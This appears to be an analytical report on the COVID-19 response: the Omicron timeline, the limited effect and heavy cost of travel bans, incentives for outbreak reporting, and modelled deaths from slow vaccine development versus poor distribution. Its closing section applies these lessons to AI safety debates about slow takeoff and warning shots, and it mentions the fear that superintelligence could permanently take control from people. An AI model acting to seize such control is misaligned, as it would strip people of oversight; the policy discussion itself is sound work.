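| 11 | Four visitors on a diplomatic mission give samples in Gaborone, Botswana |
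| 15 | A private South African laboratory notices more tests in which the spike part fails |
| 17–18 | Scientists in Botswana sequence the Gaborone samples and see unusual mutations |
| 19 | South African scientists find a new lineage in all eight samples of a first batch |
| 22 | The Botswana team tells its health ministry |
| 23 | The Botswana team uploads its sequences to GISAID |
| 24 | South Africa notifies WHO, and the lineage becomes B.1.1.529 |
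| 25 | South Africa announces the variant publicly, and Britain announces a flight ban |
| 26 | WHO names Omicron a variant of concern, and British and Canadian restrictions begin |
| 27 | England confirms its first case |

WHO named the variant only three days after the first upload, but it was already common where scientists found it. It was in 29 of the next 32 routine samples from Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg and Pretoria. Viana and colleagues estimate from the differences between genomes that the main Omicron lineage began to diversify around 9 October, about six weeks before anyone sequenced it.

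By 26 November Belgium, Israel and Hong Kong had reported Omicron cases in travellers, according to *Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on the Omicron Variant from 2020 to 2022*. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November. *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (Tsui, McCrone and colleagues, 2023) used 115,622 genomes to reconstruct when the variant entered England, and put the first arrival between 5 and 18 November. Six of the eight largest chains of transmission in England began with arrivals before the travel restrictions, and three of them may have begun before the South African laboratory noticed anything unusual.

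### What the bans delayed

In the early growth of an epidemic, blocking a share b of infected arrivals delays the local wave by roughly

delay = d × log₂(1 / (1 − b))

where d is the time in which infections double. Using 2.8 days, an estimate for Omicron in Gauteng, a ban that blocks half of all infected arrivals delays the wave by 2.8 days, and one that blocks 90% delays it by about nine. Both figures assume that the ban starts before anyone has brought the virus in, so they are too optimistic for Omicron.

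Tsui and colleagues traced at least 6,455 separate arrivals of Omicron in England by the end of January 2022. About 6% of them, mostly from before mid-December, led to some 80% of the recorded infections. Later arrivals came increasingly from countries that the restrictions did not cover. These results suggest that the ban probably delayed Omicron's spread by no more than a few days, although the study was not designed to measure how many infections the ban prevented. Britain lifted the ban on 15 December, when about 6% of Londoners were infected. A few days may still have helped while the government prepared to speed up booster vaccinations, but there was little reason to keep the ban for nearly three weeks.

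Canada's ban on travellers from southern Africa was also "largely ineffective" against Omicron, according to *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* (McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues, 2025). The United States was the source of 72% of the introductions of the main Omicron lineage that led to local spread in Canada.

In the same study, McLaughlin and colleagues found that Canada's suspension of flights from India in April 2021 worked much better against Delta. India had been the source of 95% of the Delta introductions that spread locally, and the rate of such introductions from India fell by three quarters within two weeks. They estimate that Canada's restrictions against all the variants prevented about 560 deaths, mostly through the ban on flights from India. They call this an upper bound, partly because it assumes that each blocked arrival would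 have started as many infections as the ones that got through.

Early bans could also work in 2020. *Should international borders re-open?* estimates that Australia's restrictions cut imported cases from China by 94% in the first half of that year. A ban on one country is much less useful once travellers can bring the virus from elsewhere. Iraq used targeted travel restrictions against Delta, but the variant also arrived through neighbouring countries, according to *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions*.

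### What they cost South Africa

South African tourism businesses lost over 1 billion rand (about $62 million) in bookings in about 48 hours, according to a survey of some 600 firms by two trade bodies. The figure excludes airlines' losses and visitors' other spending (Harrisberg, 2021). In a survey by the Western Cape Government (2021), 77% of the businesses that replied had lost December bookings, and 41% had lost at least half of them.

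The trade bodies also warned that firms would lose 78% of their expected business from December to March if the bans remained (Travel News' *Inbound tourism's loss is over R1bn*). This forecast was probably too pessimistic, since Britain and Canada lifted their bans before Christmas. The firms that replied may also have been the worst affected, and some tourists would have cancelled because of the variant itself. Still, losing tens of millions of dollars in a weekend is a severe penalty for reporting a variant. The head of South Africa's Tourism Business Council said the country was "being punished for its brilliant work".

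The bans also threatened the surveillance that had found the variant. Tulio de Oliveira, who helped lead the work, warned in early December that South African laboratories could soon run out of sequencing chemicals because so few flights were arriving. The effect on the number of sequences is unclear. Viana and colleagues found 248 Omicron genomes from southern Africa on GISAID on 7 December and had 553 of the main lineage by 11 December, so work had not stopped. But laboratories may have been using up their stocks, and some of the new uploads came from earlier sequencing.

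### Should a government report?

Suppose a government has found a variant and can report it or stay quiet. Reporting brings help worth H, such as vaccines and outside experts, but also travel bans that cause a loss of T. If the government stays quiet, somebody else may still trace the variant to its country, with probability q. The government then faces the same bans plus a penalty F for hiding the variant.

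payoff from reporting = H − T

payoff from staying quiet = −q × (T + F)

The government does better by reporting if H + qF is greater than (1 − q)T. Suppose T is $500 million, H is $50 million and F is $200 million. If q, the chance of discovery, is 50%, reporting costs $450 million and staying quiet costs $350 million on average, so a selfish government hides the variant. If q is 80%, staying quiet costs $560 million on average, so reporting is the better choice.

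Hiding Omicron would probably have failed within weeks, because Hong Kong had already found it in a traveller from South Africa. But the formula leaves out two temptations. A government may wait in the hope that another country will report first and face the travel bans instead. It may also avoid looking for variants so that it can't be accused of hiding one.

### Does punishment reduce reporting?

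The best evidence comes from meningitis. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated, which was expensive for many of them. From 1996, an international group offered subsidised vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined reports from 54 African countries. Compared with the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points per year after the Saudi rule, then rose by about 6 points per year after the vaccine offer.

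The fall was largest in countries that had reported few cases and could more plausibly claim to have none. Measles reporting, which neither policy affected, did not change in the same way. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a comparison, the fall shrank to 3.4 points a year and became less certain, while the rise remained clear. WHO also improved its reporting methods around 1996, which may explain part of the rise. The study is therefore better evidence that rewards increase reporting than that penalties reduce it.

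*Concealing Disease* analysed how quickly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found that both unwillingness to report and lack of capacity caused delays. Some of that unwillingness has nothing to do with foreign bans. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a survey of field epidemiologists, 43% said fear of punishment or blame had a high impact on reporting. Local officials, for example, may expect their superiors to blame them for an outbreak.

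South African scientists kept reporting new lineages after the Omicron travel bans, announcing BA.4 and BA.5 in early 2022. This shows that being punished once for reporting a variant doesn't always stop a country from reporting the next one. It is weak evidence about other countries, though, because it is a single case and South Africa's scientists are unusually independent.

Uganda faced a similar penalty during the 2026 Ebola epidemic. By mid-June it had confirmed 19 cases, nearly all in people who had crossed from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates had banned travellers from Uganda (AFP's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026)). WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called such restrictions unnecessary and praised Uganda's transparency (allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against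 Uganda* (2026)). Uganda had no new cases between 16 July and late August, when a WHO committee commended its response (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)).

The case for broad bans is weaker for Ebola than for COVID-19. *The risk of global Ebola virus spread is low* (van Zandvoort, Procter and colleagues, 2026) found 0.17 cases outside Africa for every 1,000 reported in Africa since 2000, excluding medically evacuated patients. At that rate, the Congo's 12,366 confirmed cases would lead to about two outside Africa. In October, a traveller who had passed through Uganda tested positive in Nigeria. Uganda nevertheless responded by barring people who had been in the Congo from transiting through the country, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Restricts Transit for Travellers From DR Congo* (2026).

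### The scientist who shared the first genome

In January 2020 the pressure not to share came from within China. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished sequencing the new coronavirus on 5 January, but Chinese authorities had told laboratories not to publish such results without permission. On 11 January his collaborator Edward Holmes phoned Zhang, who was on a plane about to take off, and asked to release the genome. Zhang agreed, and Holmes posted it online.

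The next day the authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close*. Zhang later told TIME that there had been no prolonged closure and that it was normal for officials to check a laboratory. A scientist working in China had good reason to be careful in such an interview, so his denial is not conclusive.

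In 2024 Zhang protested outside his laboratory after its host institution evicted his team. The institution said the building needed renovation for safety reasons and that it had offered another laboratory. Zhang replied that the offer came only after the eviction notice. Shepparton News described the eviction as the latest in a series of setbacks and demotions since he published the genome. Other scientists could easily conclude that publishing it caused all of them, though nobody has shown this.

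The delay in releasing the genome, from 5 to 11 January, was short compared with the 343 days that Moderna's vaccine took from genome to authorisation. But vaccine designers and laboratories developing tests could have started six days earlier, and an earlier release required no new technology. Paying China for lost tourism would not have protected Zhang, because his own government controlled his laboratory.

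### What the International Health Regulations require

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of determining that an event may be an international emergency. In return, other governments are supposed to limit their restrictions on travel and trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this bargain to international talks on cholera in 1851.

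Article 43 allows governments to go beyond WHO's advice, but their measures must be based on scientific principles and the available evidence, and must not restrict travel more than reasonable alternatives that would give the same protection. A government that refuses entry to travellers generally has to explain its reasons to WHO within 48 hours of acting. WHO can ask the government to reconsider but cannot penalise it.

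Eaton and Humphreys (2020), in *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response*, give an example of how little effect WHO's advice can have. On 3 February 2020, Seif Al-Abri, a senior health official in Oman, told a government committee that WHO opposed travel restrictions. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman would suspend flights to and from China.

Countries agreed on amendments to the Regulations in June 2024, which took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require WHO to consider the need to keep medical supplies moving when it makes recommendations. This could help laboratories in countries facing travel bans, as South Africa did. But the amendments left Article 43 largely unchanged, and the United States rejected them. The Regulations also do not explicitly require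 governments to share genomes, which negotiators have left to the Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex.

### Making it safer to report

One proposed remedy is to compensate countries that report new variants. If 30 governments had shared the $62 million in bookings that South Africa lost in the first days, each would have paid about $2 million. A government that values its ban at less than that should not impose it. But full compensation would have cost more, and governments would argue over which losses the bans had caused. The prospect of paying might also delay effective bans like the one Canada imposed against Delta.

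Guaranteed vaccines, drugs and laboratory supplies would be easier to organise than cash, and the meningitis study suggests that this kind of reward works. Governments could also exempt cargo from flight bans and test or quarantine travellers instead of excluding them. Giving bans a short expiry date would also help, because a ban loses most of its value once the variant is spreading locally. Britain could have reviewed its Omicron ban after a week, when it already had its own cases.

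### Sequencing capacity in 2026

By WHO's count, 68% of its member states could sequence the coronavirus in January 2022, up from 54% ten months earlier. That count does not show how many still sequence it regularly. Africa's health security has improved in recent years, but the continent still has significant gaps in critical health infrastructure, according to an index published in July 2026 (allAfrica's *Africa's Health Defenses Have Improved but Its Funding Has Not* (2026)).

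In October 2026 WHO launched a five-year strategy that includes stronger sequencing and artificial intelligence to spot threats. allAfrica's *WHO Launches 5-Year Strategy for Faster Health Threat Detection* (2026) reports that WHO aims for every country to detect new threats within 24 hours of their emergence by 2030. That is unrealistic for a new variant of a common virus. Omicron had circulated for about six weeks before anyone found it, even though South Africa had one of the best sequencing networks on the continent.

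More sequencing machines will not help much without enough samples. Before Omicron, South Africa was recording 100 to 200 cases a day, so collecting 374 samples a week would have required a sample from between a quarter and a half of all recorded cases. Many countries have cut back PCR testing since early 2022 and now have far fewer samples to sequence.

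## How many deaths came from slow technology and how many from governance?

Vaccines are the best case for comparing deaths from slow technology with deaths from poor governance, because researchers have modelled both an earlier vaccine and better distribution of the existing ones. The comparison depends on how many deaths vaccines can prevent, and estimates of that number differ more than tenfold.

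### How many deaths did vaccines prevent?

Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccination averted 14.4 million deaths in its first year based on reported deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at 2.5 million up to October 2024 (range 1.4 to 4.0 million). JAMA Health Forum published the final version in 2025 with the same figures, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. About 1.1 million of those averted deaths fall before Omicron arrived, roughly the period that Watson and colleagues studied, so the two estimates for that period differ by a factor of 13 to 18.

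Ioannidis and colleagues did not simulate an epidemic. For each age group, they multiplied four numbers:

deaths averted = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × share of infected people who die × effectiveness against death

About 216 million people aged 70 or over, living outside care homes, got a vaccine before Omicron and before they had caught the virus. For them the sum is

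216 million × 0.20 × 0.018 × 0.75 ≈ 580,000

(The paper's own table has 544,000, slightly less than its stated inputs imply.)

The 0.20 is the least certain of these numbers because it depends on how people and governments would have behaved without vaccines. Across all ages, it implies about 480 million infections among people who got a vaccine before catching the virus. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that vaccines prevented 1.5 billion infections in that year. It is an economic study that uses Watson's model and shares two authors with Watson's paper.

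Watson's estimate of 19.8 million deaths averted is high partly because its no-vaccine scenario keeps transmission as it was, including the rise when vaccinated countries reopened. So those countries reopen anyway, and the Delta variant spreads through an unprotected population. High-income countries account for 8.0 million of the deaths averted. Without vaccines, many of their governments would have stayed cautious, so part of the benefit counted as deaths averted was an earlier return to normal life.

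The other differences are easier to measure. About 4.3 million of Watson's 19.8 million deaths averted come from indirect effects, such as slower spread and less crowded hospitals, which Ioannidis and colleagues leave out. Using reported deaths instead of excess deaths lowers Watson's total by 5.4 million, to 14.4 million. If indirect effects made up the same share of that lower total, about 11 million would remain, still ten times Ioannidis and colleagues' figure. Most of the gap must therefore come from the number of infections, the risk of death and the effectiveness of the vaccines. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that Watson's model used fatality rates that were too high for older people, and effectiveness figures from studies too short to show protection fading.

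Those are fair criticisms, but 2.5 million looks too low. Ioannidis and colleagues cite one study that found 1.6 million deaths averted in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023, and another that found 1.18 million in Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022. Those two regions alone add up to 2.8 million. CIDRAP reported that a CDC-led study estimated 235,000 deaths averted among US adults by September 2021. That would be a fifth of the pre-Omicron world total in Ioannidis and colleagues' paper, though the US has only about 4% of the world's people. The regional studies may overestimate the deaths averted, since people who get vaccinated tend to be healthier to begin with, but they would all have to be badly wrong for 2.5 million to be right.

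A first-year total of several million is therefore easy to defend. A total close to 20 million assumes that people would have kept reopening while nearly three times as many of them died. Benjamin and colleagues mention a rival global estimate of 4.1 million, which relied on reported cases and so probably missed many deaths in countries with poor records.

### What a vaccine in 100 days would have changed

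*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed estimate of how many deaths resulted from slow vaccine development. The paper extends Watson's model to include booster doses and fading protection, and fits the model to excess deaths in 180 countries, excluding China. It then simulates a global vaccination campaign starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the genome was released and 232 days before vaccination actually began.

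In the model, every country started vaccinating earlier, but the order of countries and the pace of vaccination in each stayed the same. A country that gave its first dose on 1 March 2021 would have given it on 12 July 2020 instead. Restrictions and public caution were also unchanged. By the end of 2021, the model had 8.33 million fewer deaths (95% credible interval 7.70 to 8.68 million), which is 57% of the excess deaths in those countries.

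Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of the deaths averted and high-income countries for 1.33 million. Rich countries had vaccinated most of their older people before Delta arrived, so an earlier start averted fewer deaths there. India and many other countries had vaccinated few people by then.

The dispute over Watson's figures has a limited effect on this estimate. Watson and colleagues modelled the deaths that vaccines averted, and a model can make that number very large. An earlier vaccine could only have prevented deaths that actually occurred, so this estimate cannot exceed about 14.6 million. It would still fall if the vaccines were less effective than the model assumes.

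CEPI, which leads the 100 Days Mission, funded the study. The researchers say they had full freedom over its design, and one of them, Azra Ghani, is an unpaid member of CEPI's scientific advisory board. CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, said the findings should "supercharge" global commitments to the mission (van Elsland, *Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives*). CEPI also put the eight million figure in the title of its description of the mission. The funding is a reason to look closely at which result became the headline, though not to reject the model.

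The headline result assumes that people would have put up with the same restrictions for as long if a vaccine had been available in the summer of 2020. Barnsley and colleagues also tried two alternative assumptions that were more realistic, in which countries relaxed restrictions once enough people had been vaccinated. The table gives deaths averted by the end of 2021, in millions.

| | Restrictions as in reality | Schools reopen first, the rest over six months | Everything reopens within two months |
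|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vaccine 232 days earlier | 8.33 | 7.12 | 5.76 |
| The same, with better manufacturing and delivery | 11.01 | 10.30 | 9.20 |

In the last column, the earlier vaccine alone also spares the average country 70 days of restrictions. People would surely have taken some of the benefit as fewer restrictions, so 5.76 million is probably more accurate than 8.33 million. Better manufacturing and delivery add 2.7 million in the first column and 3.4 million in the last, because fast vaccination matters more when nothing else is slowing the virus.

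The model also assumes that people would have accepted a vaccine made in 100 days as readily as one that took 11 months. Heidi Larson, founder of the Vaccine Confidence Project, doubts that speed is harmless. In *The 100 Days Mission*, an article from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, she recalls that many people worried the COVID-19 vaccines had been made too fast, partly because governments began explaining them only once vaccination had started.

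### Why the shares depend on the order

The 11.01 million deaths averted result from three changes combined. Vaccination starts 232 days earlier, no country runs out of doses, and every country vaccinates 40% of its people in the first year and gives boosters to 40% in the second. Crediting 8.33 million of the deaths averted to speed and the other 2.68 million to better manufacturing and delivery (together called "delivery" from here on) assumes that speed is counted first.

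Suppose that delivery improves first, while the vaccine still arrives in December 2020. Watson and colleagues' estimate for meeting WHO's 40% target is about 0.60 million deaths averted. Speed then gets the remaining 10.41 million. The difference between the two orders comes from deaths that neither change would have prevented alone:

interaction = 11.01 − 8.33 − 0.60 = 2.08 million

These people needed both a vaccine in 2020 and a campaign that could reach them, because even a good campaign gives many of its doses after the worst waves if the vaccine is late, and an early vaccine does little for a country with very few doses.

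One way to divide the total is to average over both orders, a method that economists call the Shapley value.

| Millions of deaths averted | Credited to speed | Credited to delivery |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speed first | 8.33 | 2.68 |
| Delivery first | 10.41 | 0.60 |
| Average | 9.37 | 1.64 |

Averaging attributes 85% of the total to speed and 15% to delivery by splitting the 2.08 million equally between them. This is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but it adds no information about what caused the deaths.

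A more practical problem is that the delivery scenarios differ. In Watson's model, countries that started vaccinating late still start late when the 40% target is met, and boosters are not included. In Barnsley's combined scenario, every country starts on the same day and never runs short of vaccine. With the real vaccine date, Barnsley's delivery improvements would probably have prevented more than 0.60 million deaths, so the calculation underestimates the effect of better delivery.

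*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021 if the same global vaccine supply had been shared among 152 countries in proportion to their adult populations. Unlike Watson's estimate, this one subtracts the extra deaths in countries that would have given doses away. Deaths would have risen by 22% in high-income countries and fallen by 39% in low-income ones.

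Replacing 0.60 with 1.3 million, and allowing for earlier reopening, changes the split as follows.

| Delivery alone, millions | Restrictions | Credited to speed | Credited to delivery | Delivery's share |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | As in reality | 9.37 | 1.64 | 15% |
| 1.3 | As in reality | 9.02 | 1.99 | 18% |
| 0.60 | End within two months | 7.18 | 2.02 | 22% |
| 1.3 | End within two months | 6.83 | 2.37 | 26% |

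Speed has a much larger effect than delivery in every comparison, but the table covers only modest improvements in delivery. Moore and colleagues also modelled a scenario in which rich countries shared their doses and kept restrictions for longer to compensate. Deaths fell from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, which would mean about 3.6 million fewer deaths. Much of that reduction depends on the speculative assumption that fewer infections would have stopped Delta from emerging.

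Even Ioannidis and colleagues, whose estimate of the deaths vaccines prevented is low, think that ideal vaccination could have prevented 4.6 million deaths by October 2024 instead of 2.5 million. The difference of 2.1 million is more than three times the number of additional deaths prevented by meeting WHO's target in Watson's model. It is larger because the ideal scenario is much more ambitious, with 75% of the world vaccinated before a first infection and the best vaccines used everywhere. Any estimate of deaths from poor delivery depends on how good a campaign the researchers choose for comparison.

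### How much of the 232 days was technical?

The 232 days reflect institutions as well as technology, because institutions had some control over the clinical trials, the regulators' reviews and the time needed to make the first doses, all of which the figure includes.

Not much of the delay was avoidable in 2020. Moderna's vaccine reached its first volunteer 66 days after the release of the genome, so a 100-day target would have left 34 days for all the trials, regulatory review and mass production. The phase 3 trial alone took 112 days to give a result. Regulators could have approved a vaccine much sooner if they had known what level of antibodies protects people, because they would not have had to wait for volunteers to fall ill. Nobody knew that level in early 2020, so this part of the delay was technical.

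The largest savings that looked feasible were up to five and a half weeks from starting Moderna's phase 3 trial sooner and about three weeks from a shorter safety follow-up. If both had applied in full to the first vaccine, they would have saved about 59 of the 232 days, or a quarter. Suppose, very roughly, that each day was worth the same number of lives. Moving a quarter of the 9.37 million from technology to governance gives

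governance = 1.64 + 9.37 × 59/232 ≈ 4.0 million

technology = 11.01 − 4.0 ≈ 7.0 million

That raises the governance share from 15% to 37%. Some days of delay led to more deaths than others. A campaign that began in October 2020 could have protected many older people before the winter wave, so each of the last 59 days may have led to more deaths than average.

Production is harder to classify. Barnsley's scenario requires doses to be supplied from April 2020 as fast as they actually were from December 2020. Nobody had made mRNA vaccines on that scale, but governments had also not paid anyone to try. Benjamin and colleagues put the cost of developing and delivering the vaccines at $79.4 billion in 2020 and 2021, of which $42.7 billion was in advance purchase agreements. Public and charitable funding of development came to $13.2 billion. Early decisions to fund the vaccines therefore explain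 a good part of the speed the world achieved.

Barnsley and colleagues list what developing a vaccine in 100 days would require: libraries of vaccine designs, standing networks for clinical trials, faster ways of finding the immune responses that protect people, rapid manufacturing and better disease surveillance. Scientists could have begun most of this work before 2020 if someone had funded it. Officials in 2020 still faced a technical bottleneck, but much of the same delay is a governance problem that a government preparing for the next pandemic can still address.

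The finding that speed mattered more than delivery is therefore fairly solid for the world as a whole, at least in these models. The claim that technology mattered more than governance is much weaker, because governance's share could be 15%, 37% or well over half, depending on how much of the delay one blames on decisions made before 2020.

### Estimates from the individual cases

Researchers have also estimated how many deaths particular delays caused in single countries or regions. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* (Libotte, dos Anjos and colleagues, 2022) estimates that starting vaccination 30 days earlier and speeding it up would have prevented about 31,657 deaths in the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro. The paper attributes much of the delay to political conflict, including the federal government's rejection of Pfizer's vaccine in mid-2020.

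That figure is hard to reconcile with Ferreira and colleagues' estimate that reaching each level of coverage eight weeks sooner would have saved 47,000 people over 60 across Brazil. Rio de Janeiro has only about 8% of the country's population. The Rio model treats people of all ages alike, and it changes the pace of vaccination as well as the starting date, so it is a poor guide to how many deaths the late start caused.

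Estimates for the United States agree more closely. Jia and colleagues found at least 232,000 preventable deaths among unvaccinated adults, and a second report found 234,000, or 60% of the deaths in the period it covered, according to Science Feedback. The second report assumed that vaccines were 91% effective against death in 2021 and 79% effective after Omicron arrived. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because the two methods are similar and probably share the same faults.

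The table lists these estimates alongside those from the earlier cases. The figures for dexamethasone and Canada's travel restrictions are for deaths prevented, while the rest are for deaths that a different decision or an earlier vaccine might have prevented.

| Change | Place and period | Deaths | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Vaccination 232 days earlier (Barnsley and colleagues) | 180 countries, to end of 2021 | 8.33 million | Transmission model | Assumes doses were ready in April 2020 and behaviour stayed the same |
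| Full vaccine sharing (Moore and colleagues) | 152 countries, to end of 2021 | 1.3 million | Transmission model with fixed supply | Assumes every country could use its doses |
| 40% coverage in every country (Watson and colleagues) | 185 countries, December 2020 to December 2021 | 599,300 | Transmission model | Late campaigns still start late |
| Vaccination of all adults (Jia and colleagues) | United States, 15 months from end of May 2021 | 232,000 | Death rates of vaccinated and unvaccinated people | Ignores fading protection; mixes refusal with poor access |
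| Earlier and faster vaccination (Libotte and colleagues) | Rio de Janeiro state, to October 2021 | 31,657 | Simple transmission model | No age groups |
| Lockdown and voluntary measures a week earlier (Knock and colleagues) | England, to 1 July 2020 | 23,000 | Regional transmission model | Some deaths may only have been postponed |
| Use of dexamethasone (NHS England) | United Kingdom, to March 2021 | 22,000 | Official estimate | Some doctors already used steroids |
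| Nursing homes vaccinated three weeks earlier | United States, winter 2020–21 | 12,000 | Simple arithmetic | Assumes staff reached every home at once |
| Travel restrictions (McLaughlin and colleagues) | Canada, all variants | 560 | Virus genomes and a model | Upper bound |

The figures in this column can't meaningfully be added together. Many of the people in the American and Brazilian rows are also among the 8.33 million, since an earlier vaccine would have saved them too. The rows also measure deaths differently, as Barnsley's and Watson's figures are based on excess deaths, while Jia's include only deaths recorded as COVID-19.

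Measures can also do part of each other's work. Suppose that an early lockdown and an early vaccine would each prevent 60% of the deaths in a certain wave. Adding them gives 120%, which is impossible. If the vaccine prevented 60% of whatever deaths the lockdown left, the two together would prevent

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

In this example the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, whereas with speed and delivery it was larger. Without a model that includes both measures, nobody can tell whether adding the separate figures gives too much or too little, or by how much.

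The table leaves out the failed American test and the late advice on airborne spread because nobody has produced a usable estimate of the deaths they caused. They may have caused more deaths than some of the failures it includes. Vaccines dominate the table partly because they saved so many people and partly because governments recorded how many doses they gave each day, which makes vaccination much easier to model than advice or ventilation.

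### How the balance changes with place and time

A global split also hides large differences between countries. The table compares an earlier vaccine with meeting WHO's 40% target, each on its own.

| Income group | Deaths averted by vaccinating 232 days earlier | Deaths averted by meeting the 40% target | Second as a share of first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 1,330,000 | 20 | 0% |
| Upper-middle | 1,940,000 | 51,110 | 3% |
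| Lower-middle | 4,800,000 | 347,500 | 7% |
| Low | 260,000 | 200,000 | 77% |

In low-income countries, better delivery of the existing vaccines would have done nearly as much good as having them 232 days sooner, because vaccination campaigns there were so small that starting them earlier would have helped few people. The near-zero figure for high-income countries does not show that governance worked well there, because almost all of them passed the 40% target and the figure excludes failures above that level. In the United States, far more than 40% of people were vaccinated, but more than 200,000 others may have died because they went without a free vaccine.

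Countries with similar incomes differed too. Gozzi and colleagues estimate that Indonesia would have avoided 38,000 deaths by starting vaccination on the same day as the United States, and 149,000 by vaccinating at the American rate. Indonesia started only a month later, so its main problem was the slow pace. The researchers also estimate that nearly half of the 20 countries they studied would have needed distancing or masks to cut transmission by a further 40% or more for four months to make up for the missing doses, which few poor countries could have sustained.

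Technology could have done very little in the first months of 2020. A vaccine ready in 100 days would have reached England on 20 April, four weeks after the lockdown began and too late to save most of the people who died in the first wave. Deaths in that period depended on testing, distancing and the protection of care homes. Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist who did not work on the study, points out in LSHTM's article that more than six million people would have died by the end of 2021 even with a vaccine in 100 days. He wants faster information and better-targeted control measures for the months before a vaccine exists.

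From the summer of 2020 until early 2021, the main obstacle to preventing deaths in most countries that had not kept the virus out was probably the lack of a vaccine, and then a shortage of doses. By the autumn of 2021, the main obstacle was still a shortage of doses in much of Africa, but in the United States it was people's reluctance to be vaccinated.

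## What COVID-19 implies for dividing effort in AI safety

People who work on AI safety began arguing about COVID-19 within months of its arrival, because it was a global danger that experts had predicted and governments had failed to control. Technical researchers in the field work on alignment, getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend, and on ways of checking whether they do. Governance work concerns laws, company rules and international agreements. Many people in both groups fear that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could permanently take control from people.

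### A preview of slow progress

In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, compared the pandemic with a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years rather than days. On one common definition, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Many researchers thought a slow takeoff would be safer than a fast one, since people could learn from early failures, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Krakovna pointed out that COVID-19 had offered the same advantages. Countries could have learned from SARS, and the warning signs were clear by February 2020, yet many countries wasted the month. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

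Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, replied that most institutions had acted within about two months. That was too slow for a virus, but it would be fast enough for AI if the important decisions take years. He added that alignment researchers hope to prevent dangerous systems from existing, while governments in 2020 could only limit the harm from a virus that was already spreading. He had also argued that the pandemic posed many new problems, but when others pointed out that governments had failed at familiar ones, he accepted that novelty did not explain the poor response.

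Another critic thought the virus resembled a sudden AI takeoff more than a slow one, and expected the effects of AI to be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna answered that people are bad at reacting to exponential growth, and that someone with a harmless household robot might take it as proof that AI wasn't dangerous. She was not very confident in the analogy herself.

Shah's point about time is the best of these replies, but it depends on how fast the danger grows. Infections in England were doubling every four to five days in early March 2020, so a response that took 60 days would have let them double at least 12 times. If a dangerous AI ability doubled every six months, it would double six times in the three years a law might take to pass, which is fewer doublings but still a 64-fold increase.

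### Would a disaster change minds?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, drew a harsher lesson in 2022. He had advised colleagues to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI, by seeking a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous to study them. Few people had much to lose from such a ban, whereas AI companies have enormous sums at stake. He argued that if a pandemic could not lead to even that ban, a "warning shot" from AI (a harmful but survivable failure) would not lead to restrictions that are much harder to achieve.

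Critics replied that governments had responded vigorously to other threats, such as the Y2K computer bug and the September 11 attacks. Some doubted that anyone had tried very hard to change pandemic policy, and one person who had worked on it in Britain had found ministers surprisingly easy to influence. Soares's defenders answered that AI would require governments to do better than they ever had, so past successes gave little reassurance.

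The failure to ban one kind of research within two years is weak evidence about what governments can do, especially since the same governments had just bought vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Soares has a better case that the lessons of a disaster don't last. Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending bill, and the US government has since cancelled mRNA projects and left the talks on the Pandemic Agreement.

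A warning's effect also depends on its timing and audience. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists four conditions: the event must come early enough for people to react, make a strong impression, happen suddenly, and surprise people. COVID-19 rarely met the first two at once. The news from Wuhan in January was early but made little impression in Europe, and by the time Italian hospitals were full, the virus was spreading widely in England. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a warning moves only people who have already worked out what it would mean. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that such events are more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, and says that almost nobody is planning for them.

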